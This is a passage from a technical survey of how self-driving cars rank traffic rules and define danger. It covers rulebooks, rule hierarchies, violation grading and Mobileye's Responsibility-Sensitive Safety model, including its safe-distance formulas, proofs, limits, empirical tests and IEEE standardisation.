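| *c*: pass across the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third shortest |
| *d*: pass across the boundary by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose blockage is the most important rule, path length is the least important, and lane keeping and clearance rank between them, with neither ranked above the other. Stopping (*a*) gives a shorter path than passing inside the lane (*b*), but *b* is better because it does better on blockage. The shorter path across the boundary (*c*) is better than the longer one (*d*) because they differ only in length. Trajectories *b* and *c* are not comparable, because *b* is worse on clearance, *c* is worse on lane keeping, and blockage, the only rule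 ranked above those two, favours neither trajectory.

Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful, because they leave the manufacturer free to decide things that the rulebook's writers don't care about. The car still has to take some path, so the manufacturer has to complete the order. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car passes close to the obstacle. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the boundary. The planner for nuTonomy's test car, a Renault Zoe, behaved the same way when Censi and colleagues tested it with each ranking on a stationary vehicle it had to pass.

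For a parked car, either ranking is defensible, since a close pass mostly risks damaging the paint. For the cyclist in the earlier street scene, ranking lane keeping above clearance would send the car through the 35-centimetre gap, if being stuck behind a slow rider counts as blockage. The original rulebook can therefore be dangerous, even with the same four rules, if it applies a ranking written for parked cars to a cyclist. A careful rulebook would need separate clearance rules for objects and for people, with the rule for people ranked above blockage, so that the car would wait behind the cyclist until it could leave enough room.

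Censi and colleagues also prove that designers can extend a rulebook in three ways while preserving every strict preference between outcomes. Designers can rank two rules that were unranked, merge rules of equal rank into one, or add a new rule below all the others. A country could therefore start from an international rulebook and add its own details. The proof does not cover adding a rule near the top, where a rule about an overlooked danger to people would probably have to go. Designers who add one must recheck the cases that the rulebook seemed to have settled.

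nuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including such rarities as not scaring farm animals, sorted into about a dozen priority groups. The grouping saves a lot of work, because 200 rules make 19,900 pairs that somebody might have to rank, while twelve groups make only 66. The rules themselves can come from many places. Some could use deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory and permitted, and one of the paper's rulebooks scores collisions separately according to whether the car is at fault.

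### From a ranking to a movement

Censi and colleagues deliberately leave open how the planner finds a good trajectory. One method is the soft constraint, which Gerdes and Thornton recommend. An engineer replaces "clearance must be at least 1.5 metres" with "clearance plus slack must be at least 1.5 metres", and penalises the trajectory for every metre of slack. A pass at 35 centimetres needs 1.15 metres of slack, equal to its violation score. To rank several constraints, the engineer penalises slack more heavily on the more important ones.

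Gerdes and Thornton propose three ranked collision rules, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding the object would mean breaking either of the first two rules. The planner only needs to classify what is around it, which is much easier than predicting injuries. They accept that this will sometimes give a worse result overall, for instance if the car causes heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think society might tolerate that in exchange for a clear respect for human life.

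However, penalties on slack only approximate a ranking. If the penalty per metre of slack is 1,000 on the pedestrian rule and 10 on the vehicle rule, a centimetre on the pedestrian rule carries the same penalty as a metre on the vehicle rule, and anything over a metre on the vehicle rule outweighs that centimetre. The engineer can widen the gap between the penalties, but very large ones cause the numerical problems that Gerdes and Thornton warn about. Researchers still work on this approach. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), for example, arranges the slacks in tiers by priority.

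Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, get a strict ranking out of weights by ranking trajectories only on which rules they keep. ("Receding horizon" is the engineering term for replanning after each step.) For ordinary roads they use six rules, in this order:

1. Do not collide.
2. Do not cross a solid lane line.
3. Do not cross a dashed lane line.
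4. Be aligned with the lane by the end of the plan.
5. Drive at 2 metres per second or more.
6. Drive at 15 metres per second or less.

A trajectory can keep or break these rules in 64 combinations, and a planner that tried them one by one might have to solve 64 optimisation problems. Veer and colleagues instead award points for each rule kept, with each rule worth 2.01 times as much as the one below it. Three rules would be worth 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points, so keeping only the top rule scores higher than keeping both of the others, which together earn 6.05. A bonus based on the average margin by which the trajectory keeps all the rules breaks ties but is too small to change the ranking. The planner generates 7,776 rough trajectories from combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, then refines the one with the most points.

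They tested the planner in simulation, with a stationary car ahead in each of four situations:

| Situation | What the planner did | Rule it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast to stop, with a gap in the next lane | Changed lanes | Dashed line |
| Too fast to stop, with no usable gap | Passed on the shoulder | Solid line |
| Slow enough to stop, with no usable gap | Stopped | Minimum speed |
| Stationary car only partly in the way | Passed inside the lane | None |

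Each round of planning took a little over 0.09 seconds on average, and about 0.105 seconds in two further tests at an intersection, where Veer and colleagues added a rule about stop signs. They did not retune the planner between situations. These times allow roughly ten decisions a second, but they ran the planner on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card and gave it the other vehicles' movements in advance. The tests show that a computer can apply such a hierarchy quickly, but give little evidence of how well it would work when the forecasts are wrong.

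The method also gives little weight to the severity of a violation. If every trajectory ends in a collision, a gentle one and a violent one that keep the same rules differ only in the tie-breaking bonus. The bonus averages over all the rules, so better alignment with the lane could in principle offset a somewhat harder crash. Veer and colleagues leave the choice of tie-breaker to the designer, who could write one that prioritises collisions. They also smooth the jump between keeping and breaking a rule so that the optimiser can work with it, which makes the ranking approximate when a trajectory is close to the limit.

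The order of the six rules also has odd consequences. A car that has stopped behind a broken-down vehicle will wait there even if the next lane is empty, because the order treats crossing the dashed line as worse than standing still. The obstacle example of Censi and colleagues gives the opposite answer because it ranks blockage above lane keeping. The problems with either list are hard to see without working through a case.

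### When a tiny difference decides

Strict ranking gives absurd results when the top rule has a continuous score. Suppose the top rule measures the risk of injury and the next measures how long the car blocks an ambulance. One trajectory scores 0.30000 on risk and blocks the ambulance for a minute. Another scores 0.30001 and doesn't block it. The planner has to choose the first, although the difference of 0.00001 is far smaller than any plausible error in its risk estimate. If the estimate changes slightly from one sensor reading to the next, the decision may reverse.

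In a strict ranking, a lower rule can only choose among trajectories that tie on the rules above it. A clearance rule produces such ties because it gives zero to every trajectory that leaves enough room. But every trajectory in traffic carries some risk, and two risk estimates with many decimal places almost never tie. If a risk score is at the top of the ranking, the rules below it therefore have almost no effect.

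Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give a similar example, in which a trajectory with violation scores of 3.005 and 100 on two ranked rules beats one with scores of 3.006 and 2. To avoid this, they sort violations into grades. Exceeding the speed limit by half a kilometre per hour or by one could count as the same grade, and exceeding it by ten as a worse one. Lower-ranked rules then matter whenever two trajectories have the same grade on the higher-ranked rules.

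Grades also simplify planning. A lexicographic order over continuous scores generally can't be reduced to a single number, so planners usually solve a separate optimisation problem for each rule, keeping the best result for all the rules above it. Grades can be combined into a single number. Halder and colleagues consider a broken-down vehicle in the lane and rank avoiding collisions above making progress, and progress above staying in the lane. Collisions have grades 0 and 1, progress has grades 0 to 6, and lane keeping has grades 0 to 3. The planner can then minimise 32 times the collision grade plus 4 times the progress grade plus the lane grade. A trajectory that passes the vehicle and returns promptly to the lane has grades 0, 1 and 1 and scores 5. One that keeps to the lane and makes little progress has grades 0, 5 and 0 and scores 20, and one that collides has grades 1, 4 and 0 and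 scores 48. The two lower rules add up to at most 27, so they can't outweigh a collision, which adds 32.

Grading also makes the planner ignore real differences in risk within a grade. If one grade covers risks from 0.2 to 0.3, the car may accept nearly 50% more risk for a slightly better position in its lane. Halder and colleagues call this an order inversion, because the trajectory that was worse under the original ranking now ranks higher. At the boundary between two grades, a difference of 0.00001 again decides which trajectory the planner chooses. In their example, all collisions have the same grade, so the planner treats touching the vehicle at walking pace and hitting it at full speed as equally bad. More grades would fix that, but each new grade adds another boundary.

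*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) sets a risk threshold for each rule. A trajectory's score on a rule is the amount by which its risk of violating that rule exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. In the paper's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The top rule is to avoid hitting them, and the size of a violation is the square of the speed at impact. Staying in the lane ranks second. Keeping traffic moving and passenger comfort rank below that, and the rulebook doesn't rank those two against each other.

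| Trajectory | Chance of a collision | Expected violation of the top rule | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed and move over 1 metre | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently raises the chance of a collision because some pedestrians may take it as an invitation to cross. If the designers judge the top rule by its expected violation and set every threshold to zero, hard braking ranks first because it avoids the collision and stays in the lane. If they allow the car to stray a metre from its lane, moving over ranks first. If they keep the lane threshold at zero but raise the top rule's threshold to 0.3, keeping speed also counts as safe and is the only trajectory that breaks no rule. Even slowing gently can rank first if the designers judge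 the top rule by its worst-case violation instead and tolerate an impact at the reduced speed but not at full speed.

Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best in general, and values the method because it makes the reasons for a choice explicit. But a threshold keeps the top rule from deciding everything by allowing some avoidable danger. With the threshold at 0.3 in this example, the car drives past the pedestrians with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting one, although moving over by a metre would remove that chance.

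Designers can also give up strict ranking for some rules. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be merged into a weighted sum. In the street scene with the cyclist, the car could stay in its lane and pass with 1.15 metres less than the required clearance, or leave the full 1.5 metres and cross the line by 1.15 metres. The car crosses if a metre over the line counts for less than a metre of missing clearance, and stays in its lane if it counts for more. Merging the rules keeps tiny differences from having outsized effects, but designers must then decide how much one kind of violation counts against the other, which the ranking was supposed to avoid.

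Weighting the whole rulebook raises the same question for every pair of rules. Halder and colleagues object that suitable weights vary between situations and are easy to misread. The doubling method of Veer and colleagues avoids guesswork by calculating the weights from the order of the rules, but it doesn't scale well to a long list. With 200 rules in strict sequence and a factor of 2.01, the top rule's weight would have 61 digits. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16, so the lowest rules would have no effect on the sum. With a dozen rules, the top weight would be only about 4,300.

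The most workable arrangement probably combines a few ranked groups of rules, weights within each group, and thresholds on anything that measures risk. The thresholds and weights then matter as much as the ranking. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a reader can't tell from the order of the rules alone whether the car will brake, move over or carry on.

### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues believe that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the rules and priorities concerning safety and liability after an informed public debate, and that manufacturers can treat the rest as implementation details. The researchers put human safety at the top but consider every other priority among their groups of rules open for discussion.

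Safety is harder to separate from implementation than this suggests. The choice between lane keeping and clearance can determine how close a car comes to a cyclist, though it looks like a detail and their obstacle example leaves it to the manufacturer. They also suggest that the car could learn its minimum clearance from data, to suit the local driving culture, and argue that this can't compromise safety because the safety rules rank higher. That is true only if those higher rules cover close passes. Otherwise, in a city where drivers habitually pass very close to cyclists, a car that learned its clearance from them would do the same. A regulator would therefore have to set some of the numerical values as well as the order of the rules.

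Before ethical rules can be ranked, someone has to decide what they should be about. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, point out that earlier studies asked people to choose between victims by age, sex or social status without explaining where those attributes came from. People may spare a child, for example, because they think the child is less able to get out of the way or because they think everyone deserves a certain number of years of life, and these reasons would lead to different rules.

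They drew up a list of attributes from medical ethics, which has long dealt with the allocation of scarce treatment. It includes physical and psychological harm, vulnerability, whether the person at risk caused the danger, whether the car's action is legal, damage to the car itself, and arrival time. A hundred people recruited on a university campus, all aged between 18 and 34, then rated how relevant each attribute was in a series of traffic scenes, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Some scenes were a matter of life and death and others were ordinary driving:

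| Attribute | Life-or-death scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Damage to the car ranked second among the ten rated attributes in ordinary scenes and eighth when lives were at stake. Gros and colleagues infer that the weights may have to change with the situation, and they describe the car's ethics as a weighted sum that society can update. A rulebook could use one order in emergencies and another otherwise, but it would then need an exact test for an emergency. Programmers face the same difficulty with the German ethics rules.

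The ratings are also only a rough guide to priorities. Someone can consider arrival time relevant but be unwilling to trade any safety for it, and an attribute that scores 4 is not necessarily twice as important as one that scores 2. Highly rated attributes may not make acceptable rules either. The idea that everyone deserves a certain span of life scored 3.08 in life-or-death scenes, well above legality. But a car that acted on it would distinguish between people by age, which the German rules forbid in an unavoidable crash. Participants also linked psychological harm to whether the victim had a family, which no sensor can detect. Gros and colleagues do not conclude which attributes to keep. They say that their sample may be biased and that the decision belongs to the legislator.

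When asked whether the list was complete, the participants split 51 to 49. Their suggestions led Gros and colleagues to add energy efficiency and environmental harm, which covers animals, property and nature. Medical ethics has no equivalent of either, so a list drawn only from it would have missed them. Leaving something out of a rulebook has the same effect as giving every trajectory a perfect score on it. A car with no rule about animals would treat a road with a dog on it as empty unless another rule covered the dog, however the rules were ranked.

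## Danger as an unsafe distance

A rulebook can rank safety first without defining what counts as dangerous. The cyclist examples used a fixed clearance of 1.5 metres, which somebody had to pick. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's formal model, instead uses a car's speed, its brakes and what other road users may reasonably do to calculate how much room the car needs. If the car has less room than that, RSS treats the situation as dangerous and requires a prescribed response.

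### Five rules and a formula

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The duty can't demand absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it all close in, and the only way to avoid that position is to stay parked. Drivers therefore assume that others will behave reasonably, and RSS puts numbers on those assumptions. It begins with five common-sense rules:

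1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you can take.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

A formal version of these rules had to agree with human judgement, allow useful driving and be simple enough for engineers to verify. A rule that a car changing lanes must never make anyone else slow down would be too cautious to be useful, because in dense traffic the car would never find a big enough gap.

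The first rule shows the method. On a single lane, the safe distance is the shortest gap that lets the rear car stop without a collision in the worst reasonable case. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows for. The rear car takes its full response time to react, speeding up all the while, and then brakes no harder than the required minimum. The formula is:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

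If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The values below are illustrative, since RSS itself fixes none of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *u* | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| *a* | Hardest acceleration of the rear car while it reacts | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Least braking the rear car must then apply | 4 m/s² |
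| *B* | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

While it reacts, the rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs another 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 81.5 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is the difference, 56.5 metres. Halving the response time reduces the safe distance to about 40.4 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, as if it had hit a wall, the safe distance would be the full 81.5 metres.

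A situation is dangerous when the gap between the cars is shorter than the current safe distance, and the danger threshold is the moment the gap became too short. The proper response starts at that moment. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or more until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the danger ends. The front car must not brake harder than *B*.

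In the earlier street scene, the self-driving car was 15 metres behind a cyclist and travelling at 10 metres per second, while the cyclist was travelling at 5. With the example's values, the safe distance is 27.4 metres, so the situation was already dangerous. A car that followed RSS would have started its proper response about 12 metres further back.

### Why the rear car never hits the front car

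Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds properly will never hit the car ahead. They show that the car starts out safe and that each safe moment is followed by another.

The car starts out safe because it is not allowed to set off until the distance is safe. As long as the distance stays safe, there can be no collision, since the gap must become too short before it can close completely. If it does become too short, the gap at the danger threshold still equals the safe distance, and from then on the rear car makes its proper response while the front car brakes at *B* at most. The formula covers the worst case under these conditions, so the rear car either restores a safe distance or stops without touching the car ahead. If it stops, it waits until the distance is safe before setting off. Either way, it returns to a safe state, and the same argument applies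 the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars come to rest, but they could collide while still moving. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, rules this out by going through the possible patterns of the two speeds. If the front car brakes harder than the rear car, then once their speeds are equal, the front car becomes the slower one and stays slower until it stops. The gap therefore can't shrink and then grow again, so it is smallest either at the beginning or at the end, and the formula covers both.

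The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The rear car knows the gap and both speeds exactly, or it could miss the danger threshold.
- It starts braking within *ρ* and accelerates at no more than *a* until then.
- Its brakes can always deliver *b*.
- The front car never brakes harder than *B*.
- *b* is smaller than *B*, which is what allows Hasuo to ignore the middle of the manoeuvre.
- The front car does not reverse, and nothing enters the gap from the side.

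Hasuo sums up the exclusion of freak events as "no comet". If a comet strikes the front car and stops it instantly, the proof does not apply, and nobody would hold the rear driver responsible. The same reasoning applies to more ordinary failures. Under RSS, whoever did not make the proper response is responsible for the collision, so the proof shows both what a careful car can guarantee and when someone else is at fault.

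### Oncoming, sideways and hidden traffic

When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both have to brake, and the safe distance is the sum of the distances each needs to react and stop. The car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. Suppose the self-driving car in the street scene pulls out to overtake the cyclist when an oncoming car is 100 metres away and both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second. With the same response time and acceleration as before, each covers 11 metres while reacting. If the self-driving car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², they need another 18 and 24 metres, so the safe distance is 64 metres. Pulling out is not yet dangerous at 100 metres. But the cars are closing at 20 metres per second, so the situation becomes dangerous 1.8 seconds into the six-second manoeuvre, and both cars must then brake to a standstill. A planner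 that tested only the present moment would pull out, so the test has to cover the whole trajectory.

The sideways distance follows the same pattern. Each vehicle is assumed to drift towards the other at a limited acceleration for the response time and then to brake its sideways movement. A small margin, *μ*, must remain between them because no car holds a perfectly straight line. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) studied German motorways. It used a response time of 0.6 seconds and a limit of 1.5 m/s² for both sideways acceleration and sideways braking. With those values, two vehicles travelling straight ahead need 1.08 metres between them, plus *μ*.

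Two road users can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The required response depends on which of them became unsafe last. A car approaching the cyclist from behind on a line that would pass 35 centimetres away is already too close sideways. When it also gets too close lengthways, it has to brake, so it can't pass. On a line 1.5 metres away, the sideways distance is safe as long as *μ* is under 42 centimetres, and the car can pass without braking. The car's forward speed has no effect on the sideways distance, so this pass counts as equally safe at 10 metres per second and at 30, although the rider would surely consider the faster pass more dangerous.

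Where roads cross, the rule depends on which route has priority rather than which car is in front. The distance is safe if the car without priority could still stop before entering the other's path. A green light gives priority, but the driver must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set separate values for pedestrians. For someone standing in a residential street, they assume a delay of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The person could then move 50 centimetres before stopping, so an approaching car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius.

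Hidden areas are harder to handle because a car can be in danger without detecting it. If it assumed that every hidden spot contained a vehicle approaching at any possible speed, it could never pull out from behind a building. RSS therefore lets it assume a maximum speed for whatever is hidden, which depends on the road and on who has priority. A car passing parked vehicles can assume that a hidden child will not run out faster than this maximum, and has to choose its own speed accordingly. The formula takes the maximum as given, and setting it requires a judgement about how children behave as well as about physics.

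The car may also assume that the vehicle ahead is responding properly to whatever is in front of it. Without this assumption, a driver would have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary car just beyond the one ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that this would require a gap of 45 metres at 30 metres per second, even with very strong brakes and no reaction time, and drivers commonly leave less. But if the vehicle ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the car behind may hit the stationary car without having broken any rule.

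Under RSS, a car works out its proper response to each other road user separately, and each response sets an upper limit on its acceleration. Obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them. With twenty vehicles nearby, the car does twenty short calculations instead of one about how all of them might interact. The limits never conflict because no basic response requires a car to speed up. If RSS required a car to accelerate away from a tailgater, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. The drawback is that a car braking for the one ahead need not consider how close the one behind is.

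The fifth rule adds a duty when another road user fails to respond properly. The car predicts that the other will carry on as it is, and must brake or steer clear if it can do so without breaking its basic duties to anyone else.

### When the assumptions fail

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, tested the same-direction formula for Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, and found a case in which it allows a crash. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², both travelling at 20 m/s, with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a safe distance of 1.25 metres, since the car needs much less room to stop. But if the lorry brakes, the car gains 3 metres on it during the response time and another 4.5 metres before slowing to the lorry's speed, so it needs a gap of 7.5 metres. Hasuo's condition on *b*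 and *B* excludes this case. Koopman and colleagues instead repair the formula fairly easily by adding a second calculation for the middle of the manoeuvre.

Ice is a worse problem. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second, using the worst value in each range of braking. Here 1g is 9.8 m/s², about the most that ordinary cars can do:

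| Braking of the rear car | Front car brakes at up to 0.3g | Front car brakes at up to 1g | Front car may exceed 1g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6g to 1g | 2.2 m | 40.5 m | 72.4 m |
| 0.3g to 0.4g | 25.7 m | 100.1 m | 131.9 m |
| 0.05g to 0.1g (ice) | 621.0 m | 695.3 m | 727.2 m |

A car that always assumed the conditions in the bottom row would leave a gap of more than half a kilometre on a dry summer road, while one that assumed those in the top row would be unsafe in winter. Two cars on the same road may also have different grip, for instance if the front car's tyres are on cleared tarmac and the rear car's are on ice slightly to one side. Cars also brake less well downhill, because gravity pulls them forward, and on bends, because tyres that are turning the car have less grip left for stopping it.

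Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, or hills with patches of ice. Engineers would prove the car safe within each region using that region's values, and the car would switch between regions as conditions changed. It could use indirect evidence to decide when to switch. For example, a ball rolling into the street makes a child more likely, and a bridge in near-freezing weather makes ice more likely. Koopman and colleagues admit that uncertainty remains, but it is now about whether the car has chosen the right region. If the car mistakes an icy bridge for a dry one, it relies on a safety proof that does not apply to ice.

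The front car may also brake harder than *B*, perhaps because its owner has fitted better tyres or because a boulder has fallen in its path. In the first example, braking at 10 m/s² instead of 8 would stop it in 20 metres instead of 25. If the rear car did no more than RSS requires, it would need five metres more than it had and would hit the front car at about 6 metres per second. But this collision would happen only if the rear car was accelerating when the danger began, took a full second to react and then used only half the braking available on a good road. If it held its speed, reacted in half a second and braked at 8 m/s², it would stop more than 40 metres clear. The worst-case assumptions about the rear car therefore leave a large margin for error about the front car's braking, at least on dry roads.

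Sensor error affects the calculated safe distance. If the rear car measures the front car's speed as 21 metres per second when it is really 20, the distance is 2.6 metres too short. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, noticed that the original definitions allow time for reacting to danger but none for observing it. If the readings are 0.2 seconds old and the front car is already braking at 8 m/s², its actual speed is 1.6 metres per second lower than the reading, and the calculated distance is nearly four metres too short. An obvious remedy is to count the sensing delay as part of the response time, as Hasuo's version does by measuring the response time from the moment the front car starts to brake.

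Measurement errors are harder to fix. Any sensor has a small probability of producing a run of bad readings, and a neural network can fail to recognise a vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues excluded these errors from their proof and proposed to address them with overlapping sensor systems tested on recorded data. The proof therefore covers only the planner, and holds only if the planner has accurate information about the road.

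Other drivers can also move into the gap. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same speed. Under RSS, this cut-in is reckless because the distance lengthways was already unsafe when the sideways distance became unsafe. The self-driving car must still avoid a collision if it can, and restore a safe distance. If it drives 2 metres per second slower than the other car, it needs about 18 seconds to rebuild a gap of 56.5 metres, and in heavy traffic another driver may well move in before then.

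### RSS distances in real traffic

Human drivers often follow more closely than the RSS safe distance. Reimann and colleagues looked for violations in drone recordings of German motorways, using parameters chosen to match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 20 metres per second, their values give a safe distance of about 32 metres, far less than the 56.5 metres in the worked example. Even so, they found 99,656 pairs of cars that were in a dangerous situation at some point. Only about a third of these pairs were recorded at a safe distance for at least 0.6 seconds before the danger arose. Many of the others were already too close when they came into view.

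The number of events counted as dangerous depends heavily on the measure. An earlier study of the same recordings found 144 cut-ins with a time to collision under four seconds, meaning that the cars would have collided within that time if they had kept their speeds, and 7,219 in which the rear car was less than two seconds behind. Using the RSS distance, Reimann and colleagues counted 9,364, though with a slightly broader definition of a cut-in. They also counted 26,008 dangerous decelerations, close to the 26,846 decelerations of any kind that another study found. They infer that nearly every time a car on these motorways slows down in front of another, the gap becomes shorter than the RSS distance.

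Dangerous situations, as RSS defines them, are therefore everyday events on a motorway, and very few end in a crash. The definition marks the last moment at which a car can begin a response guaranteed to prevent a crash, so this isn't necessarily a fault in it. Human drivers can mostly wait longer without crashing because the driver ahead seldom brakes as hard as possible. But the test is yes-or-no, so it doesn't distinguish a gap one metre too short from one 30 metres too short. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) reports milder results from American data, though its safety-distance rule may not match the RSS formula. Across 14.3 million data points recorded by Waymo's vehicles, just over half of drivers kept strictly to the rule, and most of the others broke it only slightly.

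A self-driving car that keeps RSS distances will therefore leave more room than the people around it and use more road space. If every car is 4.5 metres long and travels at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,180 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 metres, about 1,600 with gaps of 40.4 metres, and nearly 1,800 if everyone follows the German rule of thumb. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that RSS can eliminate most accidents without reducing the flow of traffic, and proposes a version that would also intervene gently when a human is driving. Under the RSS formula, maintaining that flow depends on fast reactions and strong brakes, which machines can have, and on the values that regulators accept.

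Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested RSS on 6,146 episodes of one car following another on Shanghai freeways, including 223 near-crashes. They built it into two standard car-following controllers and found it too conservative. Their modified version assumes that during the response time the car keeps its latest acceleration, if it was speeding up, instead of accelerating as hard as it can. It also adds a small gap for when the cars are stopped. In the worked example, a car at steady speed would need 45 metres plus that gap, instead of 56.5. The proof still holds as long as the car doesn't accelerate harder while it reacts, which its own software can ensure.

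The modified version drove faster and more comfortably, with shorter gaps, but the change sometimes made the acceleration unstable, so Hassanin and colleagues had to adjust the controllers. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe. In most of them, the shortest time to collision rose from about 1.6 seconds under the human drivers to 4.08 seconds with one controller and 3.44 with the other. These results suggest that much of the harm to traffic flow comes from the most pessimistic assumption about the car's own behaviour, which is also the one its makers can most easily drop. The results cover only car-following, where RSS is simplest.

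### Standards and later work

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters that determine what every driver may assume about the others. If *B*, the hardest braking assumed of the car ahead, is very large, cars are safe however hard the car ahead is likely to brake, but they treat it as if it were standing still. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same point with a race car, which can stop much faster than ordinary traffic. Drivers don't leave enough room for every car ahead to brake like a race car, and a self-driving car that did would annoy the drivers behind it.

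The main attempt at standardisation came from IEEE, an international association of engineers. According to the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), an IEEE working group set out to define a formal model for decisions in automated vehicles. Jack Weast of Intel, who also worked on the study with Koopman, led the group, and Intel contributed RSS as a starting point. The published standard, IEEE 2846-2022, is more modest and, as IEEE describes it, defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of scenarios. Developers can therefore also comply using a safety model other than RSS.

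The standard left developers to find the values themselves. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived limits on the movements of road users from recorded traffic in four scenarios. IEEE then published a guide, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), on how to choose values, update them as a situation develops and check the results. IEEE warns that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It also approved an amendment to the standard in 2025. None of these documents provides the single set of numbers that Mobileye wanted from regulators, so two manufacturers could both follow the standard and leave quite different gaps on the same road.

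Taking values from recorded traffic can copy drivers' bad habits, just as learning clearances from local drivers can. The risk is smaller for *B* than for an assumption about how much room people should leave, because other drivers have to cope with the hardest braking in the data.

Logicians have tried to make the proofs more rigorous. Roohi and colleagues restated the rules for a straight road in precise mathematical terms and found that, under the wording they examined, a rear car that had stopped after a dangerous situation could never move forward again. None of the nine automatic verification tools they considered could express the problem, mainly because of the delays. Hasuo later reduced each RSS rule to a condition that the car can check immediately and a proper response that is certain to avoid a collision if the condition holds when the response begins. A trajectory is safe if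 at every moment either some condition holds or the car is carrying out a response that began when its condition held.

This makes it possible to add rules one at a time, each with its own permanently valid proof. Many rules are still missing, because each kind of traffic situation needs its own and there are a great many kinds. Hasuo lists other unfinished work, including proofs that a computer can check, tolerance for sensor errors, and rules that let a car swerve as well as brake, which would shorten the distances it has to keep.

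In 2019, Intel and Mobileye were running RSS on their test fleet of automated vehicles. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies it to the American road safety agency's catalogue of situations that lead to crashes. Engineers can also use the margin by which a trajectory meets the safe distance as a safety score, or use the RSS conditions to decide when a simple controller should take over from a learned one. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) builds a motion planner on an extended form of the model. Reimann and colleagues use only the safe distance, not the duties, to define danger in the test scenarios of ISO 34502, an international standard for evaluating automated driving.

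In 2026, RSS serves mostly as a shared reference for safety analysis. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats IEEE 2846 as the layer of safety standards that covers what other road users may do, and adds a measure of what they can expect from the self-driving car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their driving functions on remote computers over a network. Network delay lengthens the car's response time, and in the worked example each extra tenth of a second adds about 3.3 metres to the safe distance.

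## Danger as a degree of risk

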